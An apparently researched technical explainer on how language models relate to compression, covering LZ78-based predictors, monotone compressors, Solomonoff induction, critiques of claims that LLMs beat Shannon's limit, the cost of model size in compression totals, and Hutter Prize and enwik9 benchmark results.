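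For images, Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla and gzip the left half of each row of a photograph and had them generate the right half, treating every row separately. Chinchilla's continuations looked plausible at first and got worse further along the row, while gzip's were much noisier. For sound, they supplied 1,024 bytes of recorded speech and generated another 1,024, and Chinchilla tended to fall into a repeating loop. Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, judge that gzip did better on the sound test, although Delétang and colleagues gave no scores for it.

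Only the gzip half of this experiment tests whether a compressor can be turned into a predictor, because Chinchilla's samples come directly from its next-token probabilities. Gzip is a weak compressor on such short inputs. In blocks of 2,048 bytes, it reduces Wikipedia text to 48% of its original size, against 8% for the largest Chinchilla model. Even a perfect conversion would have produced a poor predictor, so it is unclear from gzip's gibberish output alone how much the conversion contributed to the failure.

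### Why one-step lengths mislead

The conversion from compressed sizes to probabilities is part of the reason gzip predicts text poorly. gzip writes whole bytes, so adding one character usually lengthens the file by one byte or not at all. thomasahle's *ZipLm with Beam Search, BPE and Progressive Compression* gives an example with the last 1,000 characters of *The Great Gatsby* as the training text and "His name was " as the prompt. Together they compress to 565 bytes. Of the 35 possible next characters, 28 leave the size at 565 and 7 raise it to 566. An extra byte is 8 bits, which makes a character 256 times less likely, so the 28 characters get a probability of 3.6% each and the other 7 get 0.014% each.

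A compressor whose output could end at any bit would still have a milder form of this problem. Mazor, Morgan and Pass consider a source that emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Code lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between the two probabilities they imply is always a power of 2. The closest available probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, which add about 0.014 bits per symbol. Over a million symbols this comes to about 14,000 extra bits, because the rounding happens at every symbol, whereas arithmetic coding rounds once per message.

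Predicting one byte at a time also hides the savings that gzip is designed to find. Its pointers to earlier copies save space only when the repeated string is several bytes long. Delétang and colleagues point out that this method can miss a continuation that would compress very well as a whole, because its first byte compresses no better than the alternatives.

One remedy is to score longer continuations. thomasahle used beam search, which extends many partial continuations in parallel and keeps the ones that compress best. With 1,000 candidates, the output included "He had cow of Dais he lawn", which at least resembles English. A faster version trained on the whole novel copied a line from the book, because a single pointer to a long passage takes very few bits per character. nathanrs, in *gzipt*, ran a similar search on Shakespeare, and it repeated the start of a speech within 200 characters.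 These methods search for the most compressible continuation, which for gzip is a repeat, rather than sampling continuations in proportion to their probability.

#### Taking the probabilities from inside the compressor

Sagan and Weissman avoid compressed lengths. They use LZ78, a relative of the algorithm in gzip, to cut a text into phrases. Each new phrase is the longest earlier phrase that matches the upcoming text, plus one more symbol. For example, the string 01100110011 becomes 0, 1, 10, 01, 100, 11.

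A predictor can get the counts it needs from the list of phrases. Four of the six phrases start with 1 and two start with 0. The predictor adds 1/2 to each count so that no symbol gets a probability of zero, which makes the probability that the next phrase starts with 1 equal to 4.5/7, or about 64%. If it does start with 1, the relevant phrases are the three that continue past an initial 1, which are 10, 100 and 11. Two of them continue with 0, so the probability of a 0 is 2.5/4, or 62.5%.

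Sagan and Weissman prove that, on every possible sequence, the log loss per symbol of this predictor approaches LZ78's code length per symbol as the sequence grows. They trained it one character at a time on 500 megabytes of short children's stories, which took six minutes. Its samples contain mostly readable sentences that don't add up to a story, such as "They were happy. They forget about the card." The comparison with gzip in Delétang and colleagues' test is loose because this predictor had far more text to learn from, but a compressor from the 1970s clearly contains a much better predictor than its output lengths suggest.

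### Order-preserving compressors

LZ78 can be converted into a predictor because its phrase list is easy to interpret. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) study whether a compressor can be converted without knowing how it works. Their answer depends on whether the compressor preserves order.

A compressor is monotone, or order-preserving, if sorting texts in dictionary order, with the vocabulary's tokens in a fixed order, also puts their compressed files in dictionary order, with 0 before 1. Arithmetic coding with a fixed token order has this property because it divides the interval among the tokens in that order. In the toy language earlier, "very cold weather" became 0011, which sorts before the code of every text starting with "very wet", because those texts lie at 0.25 or above and their codes begin with 01.

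The theorem compares efficient programs, meaning programs whose running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the text. It has two parts:

- If an efficient predictor's expected total loss is within δ bits of the entropy, there is an efficient monotone compressor whose expected code length is within δ + 2 bits.
- If an efficient monotone compressor comes within δ bits of the entropy, there is an efficient next-token predictor whose expected total loss is also within δ bits.

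These figures are for a whole text, so going from predictor to compressor and back adds at most two bits, regardless of length. The first part is arithmetic coding. The second part is new, and its construction has two stages.

The first stage turns the compressor into a random text generator. If no code word is longer than ℓ bits, the generator tosses a coin ℓ times and decodes the shortest initial stretch of the resulting bits that is a valid code word. It outputs text x whenever the bits begin with x's code word, which happens with probability 2^−c(x). If the bits don't begin with any code word, it outputs the text whose code word is the last to sort before them. This can only raise a text's probability, so the generator gives each text x a probability of at least 2^−c(x), and its log loss on x is at most c(x).

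The second stage computes next-token probabilities, which requires the total probability of all complete texts that share a beginning. There are far too many of these texts to list, but with a monotone compressor, the coin-toss strings that lead to them form one unbroken run. A binary search finds each end of the run in about ℓ steps, and the length of the run divided by 2^ℓ is the probability of that beginning.

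Shannon's code for the letters A to D (0, 10, 110 and 111), which is monotone, illustrates this with two-letter messages. An encoded message has at most 6 bits, so there are 64 strings of six tosses. The 32 strings from 000000 to 011111 decode to messages starting with A, and the 8 from 010000 to 010111 decode to AB. The probability of B after A is therefore 8/32, or 1/4, which is correct.

This method also avoids the one-step method's repeated rounding. All the next-token probabilities come from a single distribution over complete texts, so the compressor's inefficiency counts once, not at every token. If a compressor scrambles the order of texts, the strings that decompress to texts with a given beginning can be anywhere among the 2^ℓ possibilities, so binary search is useless.

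### Data that is easy to compress and hard to predict

Mazor and colleagues also prove that for some data no other method could replace the binary search if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no efficient program can reliably find an input that gives a particular output. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Nearly all cryptographers believe they exist, and most encryption depends on them.

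One-way functions make it possible to build pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator, g, stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Take a random seed s of 1,000 bits and stretch it to 2,000. Then write down the 2,000 bits, followed by the seed:

g(s), s

The text has 3,000 bits, but its entropy is only 1,000, since everything in it follows from the seed. A compressor can store only the last 1,000 bits, which are the seed, and the decoder can run the generator on them to restore the text exactly. Compression and decompression are both fast, and the average compressed length equals the entropy, so no compressor could do better on average.

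A next-token predictor must work from left to right. The first 2,000 bits look like coin tosses to any efficient program, so it can do little better than assign probability 1/2 to each, which takes about 2,000 bits. The seed that determines them comes only afterwards. The predictor therefore uses at least about 1,000 bits more than the entropy, which is 1,000 bits, and this gap grows in proportion to the length of the seed. The theorem covers all sufficiently long seeds, and the figures here show only the proportions.

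The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient predictor could compress the generator's output to noticeably fewer than 2,000 bits. It would have to give some of those outputs much higher probabilities than 2^−2000. It could do this for only a small fraction of all 2,000-bit strings, because their probabilities add up to 1. Checking whether the predictor gives a string an unusually high probability would then be an efficient test for telling the generator's output from coin tosses, and by definition no such test exists.

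The result depends on the order of the text. If the seed came first, a predictor would need 1,000 bits for it and could then run the generator and predict the rest with certainty. The compressor reads the whole text before it writes anything, so it can use the seed at the end to reproduce what came before. For the same reason, the compressor isn't monotone. The texts sort by g(s), the compressed files sort by s, and the two orders are unrelated. A web page that gives a very large number and then its two prime factors has a similar structure. A compressor can store just the factors and recover the number by multiplying them, but a predictor reaches the number first and has no known efficient way to find its factors.

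If one-way functions did not exist, the separation would disappear. Mazor and colleagues use a 1989 result by Impagliazzo and Luby to show that any efficient compressor for data that an efficient program can generate would then yield a next-token predictor that was almost as good.

Mazor and colleagues suggest that monotonicity explains why predictors made from compressors have performed so much worse than language models. This can be only part of the explanation for gzip, because its compression is weak and its whole-byte output and one-step lookahead are enough to make its predictions poor. Ordinary prose also contains few passages like a pseudorandom string followed by its seed.

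Goldberg and colleagues describe a related 2026 result by Hirahara and Nanashima that replaces the requirement on order with one on blocks. Hirahara and Nanashima divide a text into short blocks and ask whether each block has a short description that an efficient program can decode using the earlier blocks. An efficient next-symbol predictor exists if and only if the total length of these descriptions is roughly the entropy. The pseudorandom text fails this condition in its first 2,000 bits. So far the equivalence covers only a fixed level of accuracy, because the predictor's running time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

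### What "language modeling is compression" states

Among efficient programs, a good order-preserving compressor is also a good next-token predictor, and vice versa, to within two bits per text. The equivalence also holds trivially for programs such as PPM and PAQ, which already consist of a predictor and an arithmetic coder. For other compressors, including gzip, short files guarantee good probabilities for whole messages, but it may or may not be possible to compute next-token predictions efficiently. Sagan and Weissman's work on LZ78 shows that it sometimes is.

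The equivalence also concerns the total loss on a text, averaged over the source, not where in the text the loss occurs. An article that takes 3,000 bits when the entropy is 2,990 is within 0.4% of the best possible. The compressed file is the same length whether those 10 extra bits are spread over a thousand tokens or all come from one token that was certain to come next and to which the model gave a probability of about 1/1,000.

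## In what sense a language model is a universal compressor

People who call language models universal compressors use "universal" in at least three senses. A compressor can be universal because it accepts any file and restores it exactly. It can also be universal in practice because it shrinks many kinds of file, as gzip does. Delétang and colleagues use this second sense when they describe large language models as general-purpose compressors, since models trained mostly on text also shrink images and speech. Information theorists have a stricter definition, under which a code is universal if, for every source in a stated class, its extra length per symbol over the best code for that source tends to zero as the file grows.

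Almost any language model can encode any file, provided that its tokenizer has a token for each possible byte and the model never assigns a token zero probability. For some files, however, the output is longer than the original.

### Why no compressor shortens every file

There are 2ⁿ different files of exactly n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, counting the empty one. A lossless compressor has to give every file a different output, so it cannot shorten every n-bit file. With three bits, for example, there are eight files but only seven shorter ones.

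A compressor can shorten fewer than one in 512 of all n-bit files by 10 bits or more, because fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ strings are that short. Compression is useful only because the files people keep are a tiny, highly patterned fraction of all possible files. Random bytes have no patterns to exploit. When Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of them with the Chinchilla models, the output was 0.8% to 8.8% larger than the input, and the increase was smallest for the largest model.

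### Mixing predictors

Suppose a sender has 1,024 predictive models and does not know which one suits a file. One solution is to try them all, write down the number of the best one, which takes 10 bits, and then code the file with that model. A mixture does as well without any search. It gives the file the average of the models' probabilities:

M(x) = (q₁(x) + q₂(x) + … + q₁₀₂₄(x)) / 1024

The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so M(x) is at least q_best(x)/1024. Taking logarithms gives

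−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ q_best(x) + 10

With equal weights, the mixture uses at most 10 bits more than the best of the 1,024 models on a file of any length, wherever the file came from. Over a million tokens, that is at most 0.00001 extra bits per token. With unequal weights, the mixture uses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than a model with weight w.

A compressor can compute the mixture one symbol at a time by shifting weight towards the models that have predicted well so far. For example, suppose one model of a string of bits always gives 1 a probability of 0.8 and another always gives it 0.2. With equal weights, the mixture gives the first bit a probability of 0.5. If that bit is a 1, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability of another 1 rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a second 1, the weights are 0.94 and 0.06 and the probability is 0.76.

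The same idea works for infinite classes, such as all coins with a fixed but unknown bias. Coins with nearly the same bias predict almost equally well, so the number of extra bits the mixture uses compared with the best-fitting coin grows slowly with the length of the file. The Krichevsky–Trofimov code (KT) gives each symbol a probability proportional to its count so far plus 1/2. On n coin tosses, it uses at most ½ log₂ n + 1 extra bits, which is about 11 bits for a million tosses and 16 for a billion. The number of extra bits per toss tends to zero, so the code is universal for coins.

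In most data, the next symbol depends on earlier ones. Context-tree weighting, which Willems and colleagues published in 1995, handles Markov sources, where it depends on a limited number of them. A context tree specifies how many previous symbols to use in each case, for example one if the last symbol was a 1 and two if it was a 0. For strings of bits, 5 such trees look back at most two symbols, 677 at most four and 458,330 at most five.

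The method mixes all of these trees without listing them. For every context, it keeps a KT estimate of the bits that have followed it. Working from the longest contexts to the shortest, it averages the probability that the context's own estimate gives to those bits with the product of the results for the two contexts that are one symbol longer. Half the weight goes to stopping at this context and half to looking further back. A tree with S contexts gets a weight of at least 2^−(2S−1), so for the three-context tree in the example, mixing adds at most 5 bits to the code length, on top of the bits the KT estimates add by learning one probability per context.

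The guarantee covers only sources with limited memory. Context-tree weighting compresses the digits of π no better than random digits, although a short program can print any number of them.

### The Solomonoff predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a mixture of every predictor that a computer program can implement. A predictor q whose program is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ(q). If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, for the same reason that the shares of code words do. The mixture and its guarantee are

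S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x)

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

If the best predictor for some kind of data is a program of 10,000 bits, Solomonoff's predictor uses at most 10,000 bits more than that program to compress the data. For a one-gigabyte file, the excess is at most about a millionth of the original size. For a 1,000-bit file, the guarantee is useless because it allows an excess ten times the size of the file.

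For data without randomness, the guarantee limits the number of wrong guesses. If the shortest program that prints an endless stream of bits is N bits long, the predictor guesses wrong at most N times. Each wrong guess eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight, and the correct program's weight of 2^−N always remains. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the output of a fluid simulation.

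A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Wan (2025) notes in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* that the choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. A program in one language can run in another if it comes with an interpreter, whose length is fixed.

Solomonoff's predictor cannot be computed. Computing S(x) requires knowing which programs eventually produce x. Running all programs in parallel reveals more and more of the total, but some are always still running. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, connects this difficulty to Turing's halting problem, because no general method can tell whether those programs will produce x later or run forever. Any computation therefore gives only a lower bound on S(x), without showing how far the bound is from the true value.

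Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed. If it could, a short program could search for the first string with a complexity above one million bits and print it. That string would then have a program shorter than one million bits, which contradicts its complexity.

### What a model with fixed weights achieves

A pretrained language model has no explicit list of predictors to reweight, but its predictions improve as it reads, even though its weights stay the same. Delétang and colleagues measured this in-context learning by calculating the compression rate for stretches of increasing length from 2,048-byte sequences of text, image and speech data, averaged over 100 sequences. Most rates fell quickly with length. Chinchilla with 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate on all three kinds of data at every length, ahead of gzip and a small transformer trained on Wikipedia. The model had probably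 seen very few images written out as bytes in training, so most of its improvement on them must have come from the sequence it was reading.

On text, the improvement continues much further. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages. The code length per character was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, but on poetry it seemed to level off.

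A universal code would also produce a falling curve, but its curve would have to fall to the entropy of the source. A model with a limited context window cannot achieve this for some very simple sources, such as a random string of 100,000 bytes that repeats forever. A compressor that keeps the whole file in memory stores the string once and then only points back to it, so the number of bits it uses per byte tends to zero. A model that reads 2,048 bytes at a time never has the previous copy in its window, so it uses at least 8 bits per byte on average, however many times the string repeats. A longer window would solve this case, but the same problem would occur with a longer string.

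A window can also be too short to learn a source with many unknown probabilities. If each byte depends only on the one before it, there are 256 × 255 = 65,280 probabilities to estimate, and 2,048 bytes are far too few to estimate them. LZ78, the 1970s compressor that Sagan and Weissman turned into a predictor, is universal for all stationary sources (those whose statistics do not change over time) if its memory can grow without limit. Language models have no such guarantee, yet they compress ordinary text several times better than the Lempel–Ziv programs because they start with what they learned in training.

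That head start can also make compression worse. Delétang and colleagues trained three small transformers on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and used them to compress patches of greyscale photographs. The compressed patches were 185% to 216% of their original size. Even 185% means 14.8 bits per byte, compared with 8 for uncompressed data. The transformers had presumably learned that the byte values common in photographs almost never occur in text, and 2,048 bytes were not enough to correct this. The largest of the three compressed Wikipedia best, to 17%, and photographs worst.

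Mixing the transformer with a uniform predictor, which gives each of the 256 byte values a probability of 1/256, would prevent this with almost no loss of compression. If the uniform predictor has a weight of 1/1024 and the transformer has the rest, a patch of 2,048 bytes takes at most 16,394 bits, 10 more than its original size, whereas the largest transformer used roughly 35,000. On Wikipedia text, the mixture would use about 0.001 bits more per sequence than the transformer alone.

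### Theorems and experiments on transformers as universal predictors

Basu, Choraria and Varshney (2023), in *Transformers are Universal Predictors*, prove a guarantee about training on a source in which each symbol depends on at most l earlier symbols. As the amount of training data from this source grows without limit, the lowest loss achievable by a transformer that can look back over k symbols tends to the entropy of the next symbol given the last k. If k is at least l, this is the entropy of the source. If k is smaller, some excess code length can remain however much data there is. The guarantee does not extend to an already trained model applied to a new source.

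The theorem also assumes that the transformer keeps all the relevant information in its window and predicts by counting what followed each context in training. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training finds such a solution. The error scales with the number of distinct contexts divided by the amount of data. A transformer that treats every 30-bit window as a separate context has more than a billion contexts.

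To study learning within a sequence, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on many short sequences, each from a newly drawn random source, so a network had to infer the source from the sequence itself. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss here is the mixture over all the training sources. Context-tree weighting computes this mixture for sources that follow context trees, and large transformers matched it on sequences of 256 bits, the length they had trained on. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, where LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, did better.

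Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random programs, stopping each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. They prove that a network trained this way approaches Solomonoff's predictor as these limits go to infinity, if the data are unlimited, the network is large enough to represent the solution and the optimiser finds it. They say they cannot guarantee that the networks they actually trained are universal.

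The mixture that a transformer imitates covers only the family of sources in its training data. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured what happens outside that family. Each of their 64 tokens stood for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and each number depended only on its own previous value. A predictor that knows this has to learn two 8 × 8 tables for each new sequence instead of one 64 × 64 table. They trained a transformer on such sequences and then shuffled the 64 labels, so that the two numbers were no longer independent.

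The exact mixture over the training family cannot represent the shuffled source. Feder and Urbanke calculated that the mixture's excess code length would approach 2.237 bits per token as the sequence grew. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's excess was 2.309 bits. A KT-style code that learned the full 64 × 64 table would do worse at first, but its excess would tend to zero.

If large language models behave in the same way, they are nearly universal for the kinds of source in their training data, a very large but unspecified class. This would explain why Chinchilla, trained on books, websites and program code, adapted to photographs, whereas a transformer trained only on Wikipedia did not.

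### Do large models approximate Solomonoff induction?

*Understanding is Compression* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes a much stronger claim, that large models approximate Solomonoff induction, which means prediction with Solomonoff's mixture. Its evidence is the compressor LMCompress, which combines arithmetic coding with a different model for each type of data. LMCompress uses an image model for pictures and video. For text and sound, it uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, further trained on 64 megabytes of similar material.

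Solomonoff's predictor would not need a separate model for each type of data, because it adapts to any computable source with a fixed number of extra bits. The extra training made LMCompress's files 28% smaller on European legal texts and 8% smaller on medical abstracts. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because LMCompress codes text in separate 2,048-byte segments, and a few thousand extra bits would be a lot for each one.

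Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff's predictor better than any other existing method. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, present the idea as a theorem. They point out that a language model, together with a file it has compressed, forms a program that outputs the file. This program contributes to the Solomonoff sum, and the better the model predicts the file, the shorter the program and the larger its contribution.

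All of this is correct, but it gives only a lower bound on S(x), and a gzip file with its decompressor gives one too. Wan and Mei also build the model's weights into the universal machine that runs the programs, so the program's length does not include them. The theory allows any universal machine, but this choice hides a constant as large as the model. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that a rising lower bound does not show that the bound is close to S(x). They note that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that it is.

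Zenil and colleagues base their own argument on the training objective. A model minimises log loss by reproducing the distribution of its training data, and nothing in the objective favours predictors with short programs. A trained network might still have such a preference, so they also tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They had each model predict streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2 and compared its code length with that of a KT code.

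A mixture that gives the KT code a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. On each model's worst stream of 24 digits, the gap was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst. On streams of up to 256 digits, the gap levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits for the three best models and kept growing for three others.

These results show that the models lack one guarantee, but they don't rule out a looser resemblance to Solomonoff's predictor. The weight of 0.1 is a choice, and a mixture over all programs might give the KT code a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which would allow a gap of 100 bits. For the three models whose gap kept growing, it grew more slowly than the streams did, so the extra bits per digit were still shrinking. Zenil and colleagues also considered only the probabilities of the three digits, and for one model this discarded up to 83% of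 the total probability.

The claim that large models approximate Solomonoff induction therefore remains unproven. It is also hard to test, because nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictor and measure how far a model is from it.

### The claim to have beaten Shannon's limit

Li and colleagues also say that LMCompress is "shattering the Shannon entropy upper bound". Shannon's source coding theorem rules out lossless compression below the entropy on average. Their evidence is that LMCompress beats conventional compressors by a wide margin. On one set of photographs, it achieved a compression rate of 15.8%, compared with 34.1% for the JPEG XL image format. But the size of a JPEG XL file is a code length under a much simpler model of what photographs look like, not the entropy of photographs.

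In the string 01010101…, 0s and 1s are equally common, so a model that uses only symbol frequencies gives an entropy of 1 bit per symbol. A program that looks one symbol back can predict every symbol and needs almost no bits. It uses fewer bits than the cruder model's entropy, but not fewer than the entropy of the source, which is zero. Similarly, a language model can code English in far fewer bits than its letter frequencies suggest without going below the entropy of English.

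Li and colleagues contrast Shannon's framework with a new "Kolmogorov paradigm", but Shannon's entropy limit also applies to Solomonoff's predictor. Its probabilities add up to at most 1, so its expected code length cannot be below the entropy. If a computer program can calculate the source's probabilities, this length exceeds the entropy by at most about the length of the shortest such program. The entropy already reflects every regularity in the source, including any that a compressor could exploit only by understanding the text.

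A single file can take fewer bits than the average, and fewer still if the decoder already has information about it. A model that has memorised a book can restore it from almost no compressed data. Shannon's theorem still holds in this case if the entropy is conditioned on what the decoder already has. The rest of the information about the book is in the model's weights, which the figures for LMCompress don't count.

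Scheibner and colleagues treat their models' code lengths only as upper bounds on the entropy of the text. The bounds for web pages were still falling at 10,000 characters of context, so they could not say at what value the bounds would level off. They think the entropy per character of such text might tend to zero as the context grows.

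## Counting the size of the model

If the model's size does not count, anyone can reach a compression rate of nearly zero by putting the whole file inside the decompressor and leaving the compressed file empty. This model gives the file a probability of 1, so the ideal code length is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This saves nothing, because all the file's bits are now in the model. Marcus Hutter uses this example in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, to explain why the prize counts the size of the decompressor.

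### Two-part codes and minimum description length

A two-part code consists of a description of a model, followed by the data compressed with that model. For data X and model M, its length is

L(M) + log₂(1/P(X | M))

L(M) is the number of bits in the decompressor, including any weights. The second term is the size of the compressed file.

The table compares three models of a string of 1,000 coin tosses with 800 heads. It leaves out the short decoding program that each model needs.

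| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coin with a bias of about 0.8 | 5 | 722 | 727 |
| The string itself | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Five bits can distinguish 32 possible biases, which is precise enough here. Using 20 bits for the bias would shorten the second part by less than one bit. For only ten tosses, eight of them heads, the biased coin would take about 12 bits, more than the 10 bits needed to store the tosses as they are.

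Under the minimum description length principle, which Rissanen proposed in 1978, the best model is the one with the smallest combined size of the model and the data compressed with it. Hutter adds that this model also best predicts future data. In the example, the biased-coin model predicts the next toss well, while the stored string gives no information about it.

A bit of the model has to count the same as a bit of the encoded data. If it counted half as much, storing the string in the model would take 500 bits, less than the biased coin's total of about 725. L(M) also has to measure bits rather than parameters, because a single real number can hold an entire file in its binary digits. The Bayesian information criterion, a common statistical penalty for complex models, adds about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter for n data points. As Hutter notes, it would add only about 15 bits for a one-parameter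 model that stores a billion bytes of Wikipedia.

### How much text a large model needs

Delétang and colleagues report both the raw and the adjusted rate for Chinchilla on enwik9, a file containing the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The largest model compressed it to 83 megabytes, a raw rate of 8.3%. Its 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the original file. Counting them along with the compressed file gives an adjusted rate of 14,008%.

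The weights are a fixed cost, so they matter less as the amount of text grows. If a model has weights of size W and a raw rate r, and a conventional compressor has a rate c, the totals are equal for an amount of text N when

N = W / (c − r)

LZMA2, the method xz uses, compresses enwik9 to 23.0%. Chinchilla therefore breaks even after 140 / (0.230 − 0.083), or about 950 gigabytes of similar text, assuming that both rates stay the same. With settings that let it search the whole file for repeats, xz reaches 19.7%, which raises the break-even point to about 1.2 terabytes. The best programs that run on an ordinary processor reach about 11%, which raises it to roughly 5 terabytes.

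A smaller model needs less text to make up for the size of its weights. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed one megabyte of 2026 news articles with three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 2.47 for zstd. But at one byte per parameter, its weights take up 600 megabytes, and including them raises the total to about 4,800 bits per byte. Greene calculates that, with its weights included, the model would start to beat zstd at about 2.88 gigabytes of similar text.

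The larger models needed fewer bits for the news, 0.66 per byte with 4 billion parameters and 0.60 with 14 billion. The same arithmetic shows which option has the smallest total for a given amount of text:

| Amount of similar text | Smallest total |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.9 GB | zstd |
| 2.9 GB to 185 GB | 0.6 billion parameters |
| 185 GB to 1.4 TB | 4 billion parameters |
| More than 1.4 TB | 14 billion parameters |

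Any given amount of text has a best model size, because each added parameter takes up as much space as the last but saves less. Going from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters adds 3.4 gigabytes of weights and saves 0.15 bits per byte of text. Going from 4 to 14 billion adds 10 gigabytes and saves only another 0.06. Delétang and colleagues saw the same pattern with small transformers trained on Wikipedia. As the models grew, the adjusted rate first fell and then rose, and the lowest rate came at a larger model size for larger files.

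### Learning while compressing

Online compression avoids storing the weights altogether. The encoder and decoder begin with the same untrained network, which they can both generate from the same random seed. The encoder compresses the first stretch of text with this network and then trains the network on it. The decoder recovers that stretch, performs exactly the same training step and ends up with the same weights. Both then move on to the next stretch. The total length is

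Σ log₂(1/P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, weights after training on the earlier text)) + size of the program

Statisticians call this a prequential code, and Greene traces it to work by Dawid and Rissanen in 1984. Its length includes the program but not the weights, however many there are. It also includes the extra bits needed for the early text, when the network still predicts badly. The size of the compressed file is the area under the training loss curve.

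The KT code, which learns a coin's bias from the counts so far, is a very small example. On the string of 1,000 tosses it uses at most 728 bits, almost the same as the two-part code's 727. The two-part code uses 5 bits to state the bias, and the KT code uses about 6 to learn it.

With a prequential code, memorising a fact helps only if the fact comes up again, because the code must encode its first occurrence in full, before the network has seen it. Hutter therefore recommends online training to entrants who want to use large networks, though the average loss looks worse than that of a network trained in advance because it includes the early mistakes.

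Decompression is as slow as training because the decoder has to repeat every training step. The steps must match exactly, so tiny differences in floating-point arithmetic are a problem during training too.

### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize began in 2006 with a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia and moved to the full enwik9 in 2020. An entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, a program that recreates the file without outside data. The score is the size of the compressor plus the size of the archive. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, an entry must beat the record by at least 1%, and each 1% of improvement earns €5,000. The program has to finish within about 50 hours, using less than 10 gigabytes of memory, one processor core and no GPU.

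In April 2026 the record was still the 110,793,128 bytes that Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reached in September 2024, or 11.1% of the original size. They received €7,950 for an improvement of 1.59%, and the next winner needs a total below 109,685,197 bytes. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, adds a small network trained in advance to correct the main program's predictions. The network's weights take up 23,002 bytes, so it must save more than that to reduce the total.

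Orav and Knoll's program, *fx2-cmix*, is a descendant of PAQ with 461 small models. Much of its advantage comes from preparing the text. Orav and Knoll used an outside language model to measure the similarity of Wikipedia articles, then put related articles next to each other so the program could reuse what it had just learned. The language model's size does not count because it is not part of the entry. They also moved some kinds of page to the end by hand. The program has handwritten rules for English conjunctions and articles, and for the markup around Wikipedia's links and tables.

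Fraser thinks recent entries are probably overfitted to enwik9, although PAQ8, an earlier program in the same line, doesn't appear to be. Hutter accepts some tuning, but expects most progress to come from programs that learn rules from the data, since such programs would compress other texts well too. The design of *fx2-cmix* gives Fraser some support, because sorting articles by hand would not help with any other file. Counting the decompressor's size stops entrants from hiding the text in the program, but they can still spend years studying one file.

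### The Large Text Compression Benchmark

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file without limits on time or memory. The score is the combined size of the compressed file and a zip archive of the decompressor. In March 2026, Fabrice Bellard's nncp, which uses a transformer that learns online, ranked first with 107,261,318 bytes. The runner-up, cmix, combines many small models and needed 108,244,767 bytes. Compression with cmix took about a week and 31 gigabytes of memory, far beyond the limits of the Hutter Prize.

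*tufazip* (He, 2026) reduced enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, which put it in second place when it was submitted on 7 September 2026. Its predictions come from a single transformer with 163 million parameters. At two bytes each, the weights would take 326 megabytes, about three times the size of the entire entry. The entry instead stores a smaller starting network, with 34 million parameters compressed to 4.33 megabytes. The decoder copies this network's two trained layers into twelve, which then learn separately as the file is decoded. Storing the weights is worthwhile only if starting from them saves more than the 4.33 megabytes they take up, by avoiding poor early predictions that would make the compressed file larger.

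Compressing the file takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs, and decompressing it takes just as long. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that by 21 November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat this score, but none relied on a neural network alone.

Models trained entirely in advance do much worse on a file of this size. Bellard's *ts_zip* uses a fixed language model with 169 million parameters, nearly the same number as tufazip, and compresses enwik9 to 135,443,237 bytes before counting the model. At one byte per parameter, the weights would more than double the total. *Revisiting Data Compression with Language Modeling* (Tsai, 2026) reached an adjusted rate of about 18% with a small pretrained model and no further training, the best result so far for this approach. That rate is slightly better than xz's, but would have come roughly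 fiftieth in Mahoney's March ranking.

The table splits the totals for enwik9. The last two rows leave out the program code, which is tiny compared with the weights.

| Compressor | Compressed file and program (MB) | Stored weights (MB) | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
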